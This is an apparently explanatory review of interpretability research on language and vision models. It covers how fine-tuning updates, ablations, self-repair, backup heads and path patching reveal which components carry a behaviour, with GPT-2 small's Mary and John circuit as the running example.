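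In an attention head, the query and key weights determine which positions the head reads from, and the value and output weights determine what it copies. Liao and colleagues' main block was the value-output half of the attention update. They tested the MLP update as a separate block.

On the charts, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%. Undoing the value-output update did not lower accuracy. Keeping only that update brought accuracy to 82.2%, a recovered fraction of 0.808, and keeping only the MLP update recovered 0.989. A researcher would have concluded from the reversion test alone that the value-output update contributes nothing on this task, and from the retention test alone that it contributes most of the gain.

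Liao and colleagues had predicted that the value-output update would recover no more than 25% of the gain. It recovered more than that on all five tasks, from 42.8% to 86.9%.

The charts are an extreme case, because undoing any one block there cost very little (1.2 points for the query and key weights, and at most 1.4 for any block). On aircraft, which the fully tuned model got right only 74.3% of the time, both blocks mattered more when removed:

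| Task | Value-output update alone | Cost of undoing it | MLP update alone | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 0.808 | 0.0 points | 0.989 | 1.4 points |
| Satellite photographs | 0.869 | 1.0 points | 0.960 | 2.4 points |
| Flowers, larger model | 0.547 | 1.5 points | 0.862 | 5.0 points |
| Flowers, smaller model | 0.438 | 3.0 points | 0.808 | 12.4 points |
| Aircraft | 0.428 | 6.1 points | 0.682 | 12.7 points |

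(The identity between keeping and undoing doesn't link these columns, because the two blocks leave out the query and key weights and so aren't each other's complement.)

Accuracy also didn't capture some of the value-output update's effect. Liao and colleagues measured the margin, the gap between the score of the right caption and that of its closest rival. Undoing the update on the charts cut the average margin from 7.58 to 6.06, but accuracy didn't change because the right caption still scored highest. Undoing the update lowered the margin on all five tasks.

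They then asked whether the two blocks fix the same pictures. On the charts, the original model got 674 pictures wrong, and 532 of these were corrected by both blocks when each was tested alone. The MLP update corrected nearly all 674, so almost any picture that the other block fixed was bound to be among them. The overlap was only 1.8 percentage points above what independent corrections would produce. On aircraft, the shared corrections made up just 25% of the original errors, but this was 11.4 points more than independence predicts. Even that excess may only mean that some pictures are easier than others, as Liao and colleagues point out.

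### Why the two controls gave different verdicts

As a control, Liao and colleagues kept as many randomly chosen individual weight changes in each layer as there are value and output weights. They scored the result by loss, which rises as the model gives the right answer a lower probability, and which reflects small changes that accuracy misses. The value-output update beat all ten random selections on every task. It recovered 74.5% of the improvement in loss on the chart task, against 55.5% for the random selections, and 50.4% against 28.0% on the aircraft task.

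Part of the difference from the medical audit comes from block size. The value and output weights make up a sixth of the weights in each layer, so a random selection of the same size shares only about a sixth of its weights with the block. This makes it a more meaningful comparison than a random 87% of the Qwen update, which shares most of its weights with the block it is compared with. Liao and colleagues ran no such control for the MLP update, which has four times as many weights and recovered more on every task. Compared with a random selection of the same size, the MLP update might have done no better than the block in the medical audit.

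The two studies also made their random selections differently. The medical audit's results varied a good deal from draw to draw, which suggests that each draw kept or dropped whole matrices. Liao and colleagues scattered their selections across millions of separate numbers. Keeping a random sixth of a matrix's changes is, on average, like applying the entire change at a sixth of its strength, with some noise added. Every draw therefore gives nearly the same model, so ten draws amount to little more than one experiment. The ten results on the charts lie between 0.554 and 0.556.

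The value-output update's success seems to depend on which weights were kept, not just on the fact that they form intact matrices. Liao and colleagues don't discuss whether intactness could explain why this update recovered more of the loss than the scattered selections did. But the query and key weights are also intact matrices and equally numerous, and keeping only their update recovered less than the scattered selections on all five tasks (0.466 on the charts and 0.233 on aircraft). The controls don't match the size of the weight changes, so size could still explain the result, although on the charts the value-output and MLP updates were about equally large relative to the original weights.

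A third design keeps the size of the change exactly the same and varies only its direction. In *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) took the update that reinforcement learning (training by reward for right answers) had made to a language model and added it to a model that also reads images. They split the change in each matrix into simple patterns and kept only the strongest one, scaled up to the size of the whole change. On MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, the image model scored 75.0% before the transfer, 76.7% with the full update and 81.0% with only the strongest pattern from each matrix. Random patterns of the same size averaged 74.05% over ten runs, slightly worse than no transfer.

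The size of a change clearly isn't enough here. But these random patterns did not come from training, whereas both of the other studies took their controls from the real update. Outperforming random numbers shows that a block contains something learned, but to show that the learning is concentrated there, the block must also outperform other parts of the same update, which is much harder.

### Two collapses to zero

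Other researchers remove whole families of components from a trained model, without reference to any update. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) did this with two hybrid models in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*. Hybrid models combine ordinary attention with a mechanism that needs less computation because it carries information forward in a running summary instead of comparing every token with every earlier one. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 layers that use the running summary and 6 that use attention. Falcon-H1-0.5B runs both mechanisms side by side in each of its 36 layers.

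On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, Qwen3.5 got 35% right. Removing either its linear-attention layers or its full-attention layers reduced this to 0%. Falcon-H1 fell from 40% to 3% without its state-space components and to 0% without attention.

So in Qwen3.5, each family has a necessity of 1 for school maths. This doesn't help locate the skill, because removing either family takes the score to zero and it can't fall any further. The result would be the same if one family did nine tenths of the mathematical work and the other one tenth, as long as the answer depended on both. It would also be the same if neither did anything specific to mathematics. GSM8K is very sensitive to general damage because the model has to write out several steps, and one bad step can ruin the answer.

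The other scores suggest general damage. On MMLU, a test of knowledge with four options per question, Qwen3.5 dropped from 48.9% to 25.0% and 21.4%, about what guessing would give. We learn nothing about mathematics from a model that can no longer do anything. The interventions also differed in size. Removing a layer of Qwen3.5 also removes that layer's MLP, so one test deleted three quarters of the network and the other a quarter.

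Random controls confirm that the choice of layers makes no visible difference once every score is near the floor. Qwen3.5 averaged 19.9% across five benchmarks with 18 random layers removed, and 20.2% with the 18 less compute-intensive layers removed. It averaged 20.6% with 6 random layers removed, and 21.0% with the attention layers removed.

Borobia and colleagues therefore used perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token and has no such floor. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Qwen3.5's perplexity rose from 7.6 to 625 without attention and to 268,337 without the layers that need less compute. The two families do differ on this measure, though the second test removed three times as many layers.

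Removing 6 random layers gave an average perplexity of 41,154, which is 66 times the 625 from removing the 6 attention layers. Borobia and colleagues suggest, with a warning about the high variance, that removing a family may do less harm than removing arbitrary layers. But the random average comes from only five draws, and one of them included the model's first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350, so removing random layers did less harm on average than removing the attention layers until that one critical layer was included. The first layer is not an attention layer, so the attention test could not have removed it. A better control would keep that layer in place, or at least report the median.

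Removing a mechanism from fewer layers gave a more informative result. In Falcon-H1, Borobia and colleagues removed either attention or the less compute-intensive mechanism that runs beside it, from only the middle third of the layers. Without attention, the model scored 44.1% on MMLU and solved none of 50 maths problems. Without the other mechanism, it scored 45.4% and solved 14. The difference in maths is meaningful because general knowledge suffered about equally in both cases and the model still worked well enough to take the test. Something in those middle attention layers probably matters more to multi-step arithmetic than the mechanism beside them. However, fifty problems is a small sample, and the test replaced each output with zeros, so it has the drawbacks of that method.

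### What a percentage assumes

Researchers often summarize results like these as a share for each component family. These shares have a clear meaning if the families' effects are additive, which most of these experiments provide a way to check.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with an unusually small update. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, or adapter, for each matrix. At rank 1, the smallest setting, each adapter can change its matrix in only one direction. They trained 192 adapters on MLP matrices and 256 on attention matrices, using a thousand worked solutions from a reasoning model. Together, the adapters have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, and they recovered 73% to 90% of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning.

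They then switched off all the attention adapters, and in a separate run all the MLP adapters. Switching off one set is the same as keeping the other, so these are retention tests too. As fractions of the gain from the full set of adapters, the results were:

| Adapters kept | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP only | 0.868 | 0.500 | 0.278 |
| Attention only | 0.132 | −0.375 | 0.167 |
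| Sum | 1.000 | 0.125 | 0.445 |

Ward and colleagues conclude that the MLP adapters drive most of the improvement. This is a fair description of the results on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, where 87% of the gain can be attributed to the MLP adapters and 13% to the attention adapters. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, switching off the attention adapters removes 72% of the gain, and switching off the MLP adapters removes 83%. Each set of adapters provides little of the gain without the other, so dividing the gain between them doesn't make sense.

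The MLP adapters score higher on all three tests, but the size of their lead is uncertain on GPQA and AIME because the raw counts are small. On GPQA, the two partial models differ by two right answers out of 198. On AIME, the whole gain is eight problems out of 30.

The same approach can produce shares far above 100% when it is applied to layers instead of families. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, compared image-reading models before and after reinforcement learning, using three published training recipes. They divided each model into an early, a middle and a late third, and transplanted thirds from the model after reinforcement learning into the model before it, in every combination. They concluded that the useful changes are in the middle and late layers.

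Transplanting both the middle and late thirds raised reasoning scores on text-only maths in all three recipes, by 3, 1 and 4 points. But in the second recipe, transplanting only the early third raised the score by 19 points, from 60 to 79. The complete reinforced model scored 62, a gain of 2 points, so the early layers would account for 950% of the gain. In the first recipe, the score was 78 both before and after reinforcement learning, so the recovered fraction is undefined. In the third, transplanting the early layers alone gave the same score as transplanting the middle and late layers together.

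Li and colleagues look for the combination that helps every time rather than computing such fractions. The middle and late layers pass that test, but it is a weak test when the steady improvements are as small as 1 point and other combinations swing by 19 points.

They also ran a different kind of necessity test, repeating the reinforcement learning with one third of the layers frozen. Most of the improvement remained when the late layers were frozen, although they say in their summary that freezing these layers eliminates it. The reasoning score rose from 26 to 34 both with and without the late layers frozen. On a second measure, of whether the model answers correctly both from a picture and from a description of it, the score rose from 21 to 29 without freezing and to 27 with the late layers frozen. Even a large loss would have meant something different from a loss in a reversion test.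 Freezing tests whether training can reach the skill without changing those layers, and the other layers can learn something else to compensate.

Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) give the most explicit division in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*. They studied how a 32-layer language model rearranges sentences, for instance from active to passive, and attribute 65% of the total effect to MLP layers and 35% to attention. They set the output of every attention head and every MLP layer to zero, one at a time, recorded how much the probability of the right token fell each time, and added up the drops for each family.

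Adding up the drops in performance assumes that each part's effect is independent of the others, and the total also depends on the size of the units removed. Imagine that a model needs one MLP layer and either of two heads to produce an answer. Removing the MLP layer eliminates the answer, but removing one head has no effect because the other takes over, so the sum attributes 100% of the effect to the MLP layer and 0% to attention. Removing both heads together, as one attention layer, would make the split 50:50. Chen and colleagues removed whole MLP layers but only one attention head at a time, so their method would miss any heads that substitute for each other in this way.

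Using zeros also inflates some drops more than others, and probabilities don't add up even when the underlying scores do. A share of the effect also needs a baseline for comparison. Chen and colleagues report that 38% of the effect is concentrated in layers 24 to 32, which they describe as the final third of the network. If the effect were spread evenly over all the layers, those layers would have between a quarter and a third of it.

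For the Qwen pair, *Beyond Endpoint Gains*, the medical audit, reports two tests of the same update on seven kinds of matrix, three in the MLP layers and four in the attention layers. One test applies the update to a single kind of matrix at a time, and the other applies it to all but one. Adding up what each kind recovers alone gives the MLP layers 86% of the total and attention 14%. Adding up the losses from leaving out each kind, which is Chen and colleagues' method, gives the MLP layers 17% and attention 83%. Each loss is at most eight questions, so the second split could easily change with another exam. The losses are small because the rest of the update works nearly as well without any one kind of matrix.

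## Why can a block matter when removing it changes little?

In the CLIP experiments, undoing the value-output update did not reduce accuracy on the charts, even though that update alone recovered most of the gain. A small drop in accuracy after removing a part therefore doesn't show that the part does nothing.

Redundancy is the simplest explanation. Suppose two heads each add 10 to the score of the right answer, which needs only 5 to score highest. Removing either head leaves accuracy unchanged, as in an OR circuit, but the score drops by 10. Self-repair is harder to detect because it also reduces the drop in the score. After an ablation, later parts of the network change their outputs in ways that make up for some of what the ablated part contributed.

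### Direct and total effects

Suppose a head adds 10 units to the right answer's score of 25, and ablating the head lowers the score only to 22. The head's direct effect is 10, the amount its own output adds to the score. Its total effect is 3, the amount the score falls when all later parts recompute. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the gap between the two changes:

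self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect = −3 − (−10) = 7

Later parts restored 7 of the 10 units. They could have done this in two quite different ways:

| Contribution to the score | Backup: before → after | Cancellation: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The ablated head | 10 → 0 | 10 → 0 |
| A later part | 0 → 7 | −7 → 0 |
| Everything else | 15 → 15 | 22 → 22 |
| Score | 25 → 22 | 25 → 22 |

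A backup component starts performing the head's function when the head is removed. A cancelling component subtracts 70% of whatever the head adds, so it has nothing to subtract when the head is removed.

Freezing the later part at its original output lowers the score to 15 whether that part is a backup or a cancelling part. This shows that the later part did the repairing, but not which kind of part it is. To find out, a researcher can ablate the later part as well. The score then drops from 22 to 15 if it is a backup and stays at 22 if it is a cancelling part.

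Removing a block that contains both the head and its backup does 10 units of damage, while removing one that contains the head and the part that cancels it does only 3. The attention layers together can contain all these kinds of heads, which may be why ablating every head in GPT-2 small did less harm than ablating only a published circuit.

The final normalisation can also restore part of a loss. It divides the residual stream by its size, so if an ablation shrinks the stream, the remaining contributions become larger. If the stream shrinks by 2%, the remaining 15 units become about 15.3. For normalisation to restore all 7 lost units, the stream would have to shrink by almost a third.

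### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed self-repair in 2022, while tracing GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John task. Three heads called name movers copy the right name to the output, and eight others act as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the backups compensate. Ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

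McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it factual prompts, such as one asking which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than its direct effect implied. They had expected at least as much damage, because ablation also removes the layer's output from the input to later layers.

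When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more and many of the later MLP layers subtracted less. They named the compensation by another attention layer after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads. Heimersheim and Nanda put the average compensation in that study at about 0.7 of the original effect, so the invented example above is close to a real case.

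Chinchilla was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout would have been an obvious reason for the model to develop backup components, so the self-repair needed another explanation.

Both of these early studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary training text, in models of several families and sizes. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, but it was incomplete and erratic. Later parts of the model could restore very little of a head's effect on one token and more than all of it on another, where the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

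They also found self-repair for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. No attention or MLP layer follows these heads, so only the final normalisation could be responsible. Heads often push the stream in the same direction as other components, so removing one tends to make the stream smaller, and normalisation then scales up what remains. They estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair.

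The choice of replacement affects how often this happens. For one head in the smaller Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the stream shrank 91% of the time when the head's output was resampled and 100% when it was set to zero. Zeroing another head in that model could raise the right answer's score even when the head had been helping.

### How much does each mechanism restore?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide the repair into its parts. They use the Mary and John task and ablate retrieval heads, which look back at the right name and raise its score. Other heads, called copy-suppression heads, look back at whichever name the model is about to predict and lower its score. The accounting is

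D = H + R + B + N

where D is the direct contribution lost with the ablated heads and H is the actual fall in the logit difference. R is the part restored by weaker copy suppression, B is the net change in what all the other heads and MLP layers contribute, and N is the effect of the final normalisation.

In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, ablating ten heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and backup by other components for 0.51, or about half, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. The repair therefore came from more than one mechanism.

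The balance also changes with model size. Gupta and colleagues ablated heads with similar direct contributions in six Pythia models, which all learned from the same data in the same order. They then repeated the test with the most responsive backup heads frozen at their original outputs, and again with the suppression heads frozen too:

| Parameters | Direct contribution lost | Fall in score | Fall with backups frozen | Fall with both frozen |
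|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models did slightly better without the heads. A researcher who relied on ablation alone would have concluded that these heads were useless or harmful. In the three larger models, more than half of the loss reached the output.

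In the 410-million-parameter model, most of the repair came from weaker suppression. Its suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the final logit difference, compared with 0.2 logits in the 12-billion-parameter model. Weakening suppression can therefore repair much less in the larger models.

With both kinds of head frozen, the three largest models lost more than the ablated heads had directly contributed. The ablation must therefore also have weakened other later components. McGrath and colleagues had expected this kind of indirect damage, some of which self-repair normally hides.

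These results come from one task with templated sentences, although the general trend also appears in a second model family, OPT. They give reason to be cautious about the many ablation results from GPT-2 small. If ablating a part barely changes a small model's output, that is weak evidence that the part did little, and it may not predict well what would happen in a large model.

### Do backups switch on?

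Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts that compensate for a removed component were already active before the removal, although the word "backup" suggests a head that does nothing until the main head fails. They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

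They paired each statement with a version that changed only the claimed fact, then set these core neurons to values between and beyond those they take on the two statements. The dose, λ, is 1 at the neuron's normal value, −1 at its value on the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. A part that switches on only when the signal fails should show no change at first and then a rise. Instead, the contribution E of most later parts followed a nearly straight line between λ = −1 and λ = 1:

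E(λ) = own + γλ

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later neurons and directions, and 68 had a slope, γ, reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, meaning they supported the correct verdict more as the core neurons supported it less. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary and John task followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

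However, a part can have a negative slope without opposing the right answer in the intact model. If own is 1 and γ is −1, the part contributes 0 at the normal dose and 1 at the halfway point, so it would look like a dormant backup that responds gradually. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues feature in each model did oppose the verdict at the normal dose, but the GPT-2 backups had a positive direct contribution of 0.57 with the name movers still in place. The two studies measure contribution differently, so these results don't contradict each other. Both count against the idea that backups are inactive until they are needed.

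Ordinary ablation can also strengthen the signal it is meant to remove. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 on a true statement and 5 on its false partner. To remove the true-or-false signal, a researcher should set the neuron to the midpoint, 4. Setting it to 0 instead gives the true statement a dose of 4, which is four times the normal signal in the normal direction, and gives the false statement a dose of −4. Zero ablation therefore sends later layers a strong "true" signal for both statements. The dose also varies between prompts, which makes it hard to compare the amount of self-repair across studies.

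Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Ahmad and colleagues replaced a neuron's value with its value on the opposite statement, which doesn't necessarily make the residual stream smaller. So how much each mechanism contributes depends on the intervention as well as the model.

### Looking for backups in the altered model

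Ablation in the intact model can't distinguish a completely inactive backup head from an irrelevant one, because removing either changes nothing. Gong and colleagues therefore search for backups after removing the primary heads. Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts with primary heads that the researcher already knows, such as the three name movers.

First, they ablate each of the other 141 heads in the intact model, one at a time, and record how much the output changes. Next, they remove the name movers and take the altered model's output as the new baseline. They ablate each of the 141 heads again, measure the change from the new baseline, and subtract the head's original effect:

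score = effect with the primary heads removed − effect with them present

The eight heads with the highest scores are the proposed backups. The subtraction excludes heads that matter equally in both models, such as those that support general language processing. A cancelling part would get a negative score because it has less effect when there is nothing to cancel. This method therefore finds backups but not the other kinds of self-repair.

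On GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other trios of heads that did similar damage, the 94.1% fell to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads they remove and not just on how much damage the removal does. The ranking is less accurate at the very top, where false candidates are mixed in with the true backups (average precision 0.557).

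They then added the top eight heads to the circuit and measured its incompleteness. This score compares how much removing the name movers changes the result in the full model and in a model where only the circuit's heads are active. A score of 0 means that the removal has the same effect in both. They also ran a freezing test, in which they removed the name movers while holding the chosen heads at their original outputs. The extra loss shows how much damage those heads had been repairing.

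| Circuit | Incompleteness | Extra loss in freezing test |
|---|---|---|
| Primary circuit | 0.474 | – |
| Primary circuit and random heads | 0.499 | 0.27 |
| Documented circuit | 0.300 | 0.57 |
| Primary circuit and heads from conditional co-ablation | 0.236 | 0.90 |
| Primary circuit and heads from conditional energy | 0.181 | 0.03 |

Conditional energy ranks heads by their effect in the altered model without subtracting their original effect. It had the best incompleteness score, but it was worse than conditional co-ablation at finding the known backups (75.8% against 94.1%), and freezing its eight heads caused almost no extra loss. Ablating those heads along with the name movers also disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text over three times as much as ablating the heads from conditional co-ablation. A set of heads can evidently bring the circuit's response closer to the full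 model's without doing the repair. The documented circuit had an incompleteness score of 0.300, worse than both searches.

Outside this well-studied circuit, the evidence is weaker. The scores correlated with directly measured repair in the expected direction in eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. The method also needs a primary set to start from, so a researcher who has missed the main heads because of self-repair will have to find them some other way.

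### Scoring heads in sets

Single-component scores miss joint effects because each is measured with every other component intact. In the backup example, ablating the head does 3 units of damage and ablating the backup does none, but ablating both does 10. That 10 can't be calculated from the two separate scores. In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

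Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, borrow an idea from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw seems to make no difference if we only compare what happens with and without it. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, her throw does make a difference.

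In a language model, the parts that researchers hold fixed are called witnesses. They are components downstream of the ablated set, and the witness set W keeps them at the values they had on the original prompt, so they can't compensate. For a set of heads M, the effect is

effect(M; W) = Y(M clean, W clean) − Y(M corrupted, W clean)

where Y is the score on the original prompt. In the Mary and John task, the name movers had an effect of 0.14 without witnesses and the backups had an effect of 0.74, so the backups looked more important. With witnesses, the name movers came out ahead by 1.16 to 0.60.

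Holding every later part fixed would also leave out the head's useful indirect effects. Researchers rarely know which parts to hold fixed (the "witnesses"), so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over randomly drawn witnesses.

Testing every set of heads is impossible, so the researchers built a search method called JuntaLearner. It gives each head an adjustable chance of being selected, draws sets of heads, patches each set as a whole, and raises the chances of heads in damaging sets. It starts with large sets, which can reveal joint effects, and gradually moves to smaller ones. The researchers can also choose how many witnesses to hold fixed.

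JuntaLearner was tested on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. With one setting per model, it scored 0.65 on how much removing a small circuit damages the task, while exact patching of one head at a time scored 0.64. Both methods scored 0.59 on faithfulness. On damage to the task minus damage to other tasks, JuntaLearner scored 0.48 and patching 0.47. Choosing the best settings for each task and measure raised JuntaLearner's scores to 0.67, 0.61 and 0.54, but that comparison favours it, because the settings were chosen using the same scores that were reported.

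Accounting for joint effects has so far improved the average ranking very little, even though it reverses the order of the two groups in the Mary and John task. Holding all eligible witnesses fixed lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama, and on Qwen it improved only the measure that subtracts damage to other tasks. Training on sets of heads worked better than training on single heads.

JuntaLearner did somewhat better on the public test of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which covers twelve combinations of model and task. A single untuned run beat exact one-at-a-time scoring on all three measures. JuntaLearner is also faster on large models. On Llama's slowest task it took 14 to 16 minutes, while exact scoring took 97.

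### Removing a whole community

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, finds sets of heads without ablating anything first. Wang uses the weights to measure, for every pair of heads, how closely the directions the earlier head writes to the residual stream match those the later head reads. Grouping the strongly connected heads of GPT-2 small gives five communities. One has 30 heads, including all five of the model's main induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

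To test this copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Nothing in the first half is predictable, so the improvement in prediction in the second half measures how well the model copies. Fixing the outputs of the five induction heads at their averages removed 60.8% of the improvement, and fixing those of the whole community removed 94.7%. Fixing random sets matched for the number of heads in each layer typically removed 1.9%, so the number of heads doesn't explain the result.

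A researcher who tested only the five known heads would have concluded that more than a third of the capability came from elsewhere. But the community is a fairly coarse block, containing about a fifth of GPT-2 small's heads. Wang repeated the community test on other models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, and in the larger ones a community can include more than half of the heads in a layer.

Wang attributes the gap between 60.8% and 94.7% to redundancy, since the other 25 heads do almost nothing when ablated individually. That is plausible, because heads that can replace one another would look unimportant when ablated one at a time. Some of the gap could also come from heads that jointly supply information the induction heads need. Ablating only the 25 other heads would help distinguish these explanations. The five induction heads should preserve most of the copying if the others are mainly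 substitutes, but copying should collapse if the others mainly supply that information.

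## How do researchers narrow a block down to heads, neurons and connections?

The community of 30 heads accounts for nearly all of GPT-2 small's copying, but ablating it doesn't show which heads supply information to which others. To find that out, researchers repeat the same kinds of test on smaller units. They usually start with layers and token positions, then test single heads and neurons, then the connections between them, and finally discard any parts the behaviour doesn't depend on.

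Some choices researchers make beforehand limit what they can find. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual workflow. The researcher picks a behaviour, prompts that produce it and a score, decides how small the units should be, and then patches one unit after another. Most researchers repeat these steps several times with slightly different prompts or units.

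### Layers and positions

The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" has 14 tokens, and GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so there are 168 places to patch the residual stream. Suppose the corrupted prompt changes only the second "Mary" to "John", which makes "Mary" the right answer. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at that word, so restoring the stream there brings back the answer "John". After the last layer, only the stream at the final word matters. The information must therefore move from the changed word to the final word between those layers, and patching each of the 168 places in turn shows where. Based on what researchers know about this task, the move should happen mostly in layers 7 and 8, counting from 0.

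The sweep shows when the information is at which word, but not which component put it there.

Testing whole layers one at a time can also miss joint effects. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, ablated each of GPT-2 small's MLP layers separately on this task and found that only the first mattered much. When they ablated the other eleven together, the logit difference fell from about 3.6 to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name.

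### Heads and neurons

Researchers next patch one head or one neuron at a time. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 36,864 MLP neurons, so they can test every head quickly, but testing every neuron takes much longer.

Patching each unit measures its total effect on the score. It misses heads that can replace one another, and it doesn't distinguish a head that writes the answer from one that controls where another head attends, because patching either one changes the output.

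### Single connections

Patching a head's output changes the input of every later part that reads it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to change the input of one chosen reader only. For a sending head and a receiving head, it works like this:

1. Run the original prompt and a second prompt with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sending head set to its value from the second prompt and all other heads frozen at their original values. Let the MLP layers recompute.
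3. Record the input that the receiving head would get in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replace only that input with the recorded one, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

In path patching, the receiver can also be the final state of the residual stream, and the patch then measures the sending head's direct effect on the output. If the receiver is a head, researchers can replace only the input to its queries, which affects which positions it attends to, or only the input to its values, which affects what it copies. This lets them test what kind of information a connection carries as well as whether the connection matters.

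However, the method treats MLP layers as part of the connections between heads. If one head affects another through three MLP layers that transform its signal, the effect still counts as a direct connection between the two heads. The method also tests one connection at a time, so it has the same problem with substitutes as the sweep over heads.

### The circuit for the Mary and John task

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output. They used sentences made from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of these sentences.

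Path patching to the output picked out three heads that raise the right name's score and two that lower it. Next they asked which heads influence where those first three look, and found four. They then asked what supplies the information that the four carry, and so on down to the early layers. The result is a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
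| Previous-token heads | 2 | At the word after the first "Mary", record that "Mary" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "Mary", look back at the first and signal its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "Mary", look at the word after the first one and signal the same position |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this signal to the last word and steer the name movers away from "Mary" |
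| Name movers | 3 | Look at the remaining name, "John", and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Look at "John" and lower its score |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Do the name movers' work when those are ablated |

Each head matters only at particular words, so the circuit contains just 1.1% of all combinations of head and position.

The patching results alone show only that these heads matter. For most groups, Wang and colleagues also tested what the heads do. If a name mover copies whatever it attends to, its weights should raise the score of any name it receives as input. The researchers fed each head the residual stream at a name's position and checked whether that name was among the head's top five outputs. All three name movers passed more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

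They also separated two signals in the S-inhibition heads, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. They patched these heads with outputs from prompts that reversed one signal or both. Reversing the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, and reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99. Reversing both lowered it to −3.16, so the model favored the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favored the right one. Position had the larger effect, so the heads mostly pass on where the repeated name is, a specific claim about their role that this test could have refuted.

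The circuit also suggests a way to make the model fail. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, then repeating the right name as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence that does this, such as "John had a good day", raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a sentence about Mary instead lowered it to 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

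The researchers didn't work out why the S-inhibition heads attend to the positions they do, and they only speculate that the negative name movers make the model's predictions less confident. They kept every MLP layer in place throughout, so "a circuit of 26 heads" means 26 heads plus all the MLP layers, including the eleven that the task needs as a group.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues defined three tests of the whole circuit. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(S) the average logit difference when everything outside a set of heads S is mean-ablated. They took the means from prompts with three unrelated names, because means over the task's own prompts would preserve the information that one name is repeated.

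The circuit is faithful if its score, F(C), is close to the full model's score, F(M). The model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 less, which is 87% of the model's score.

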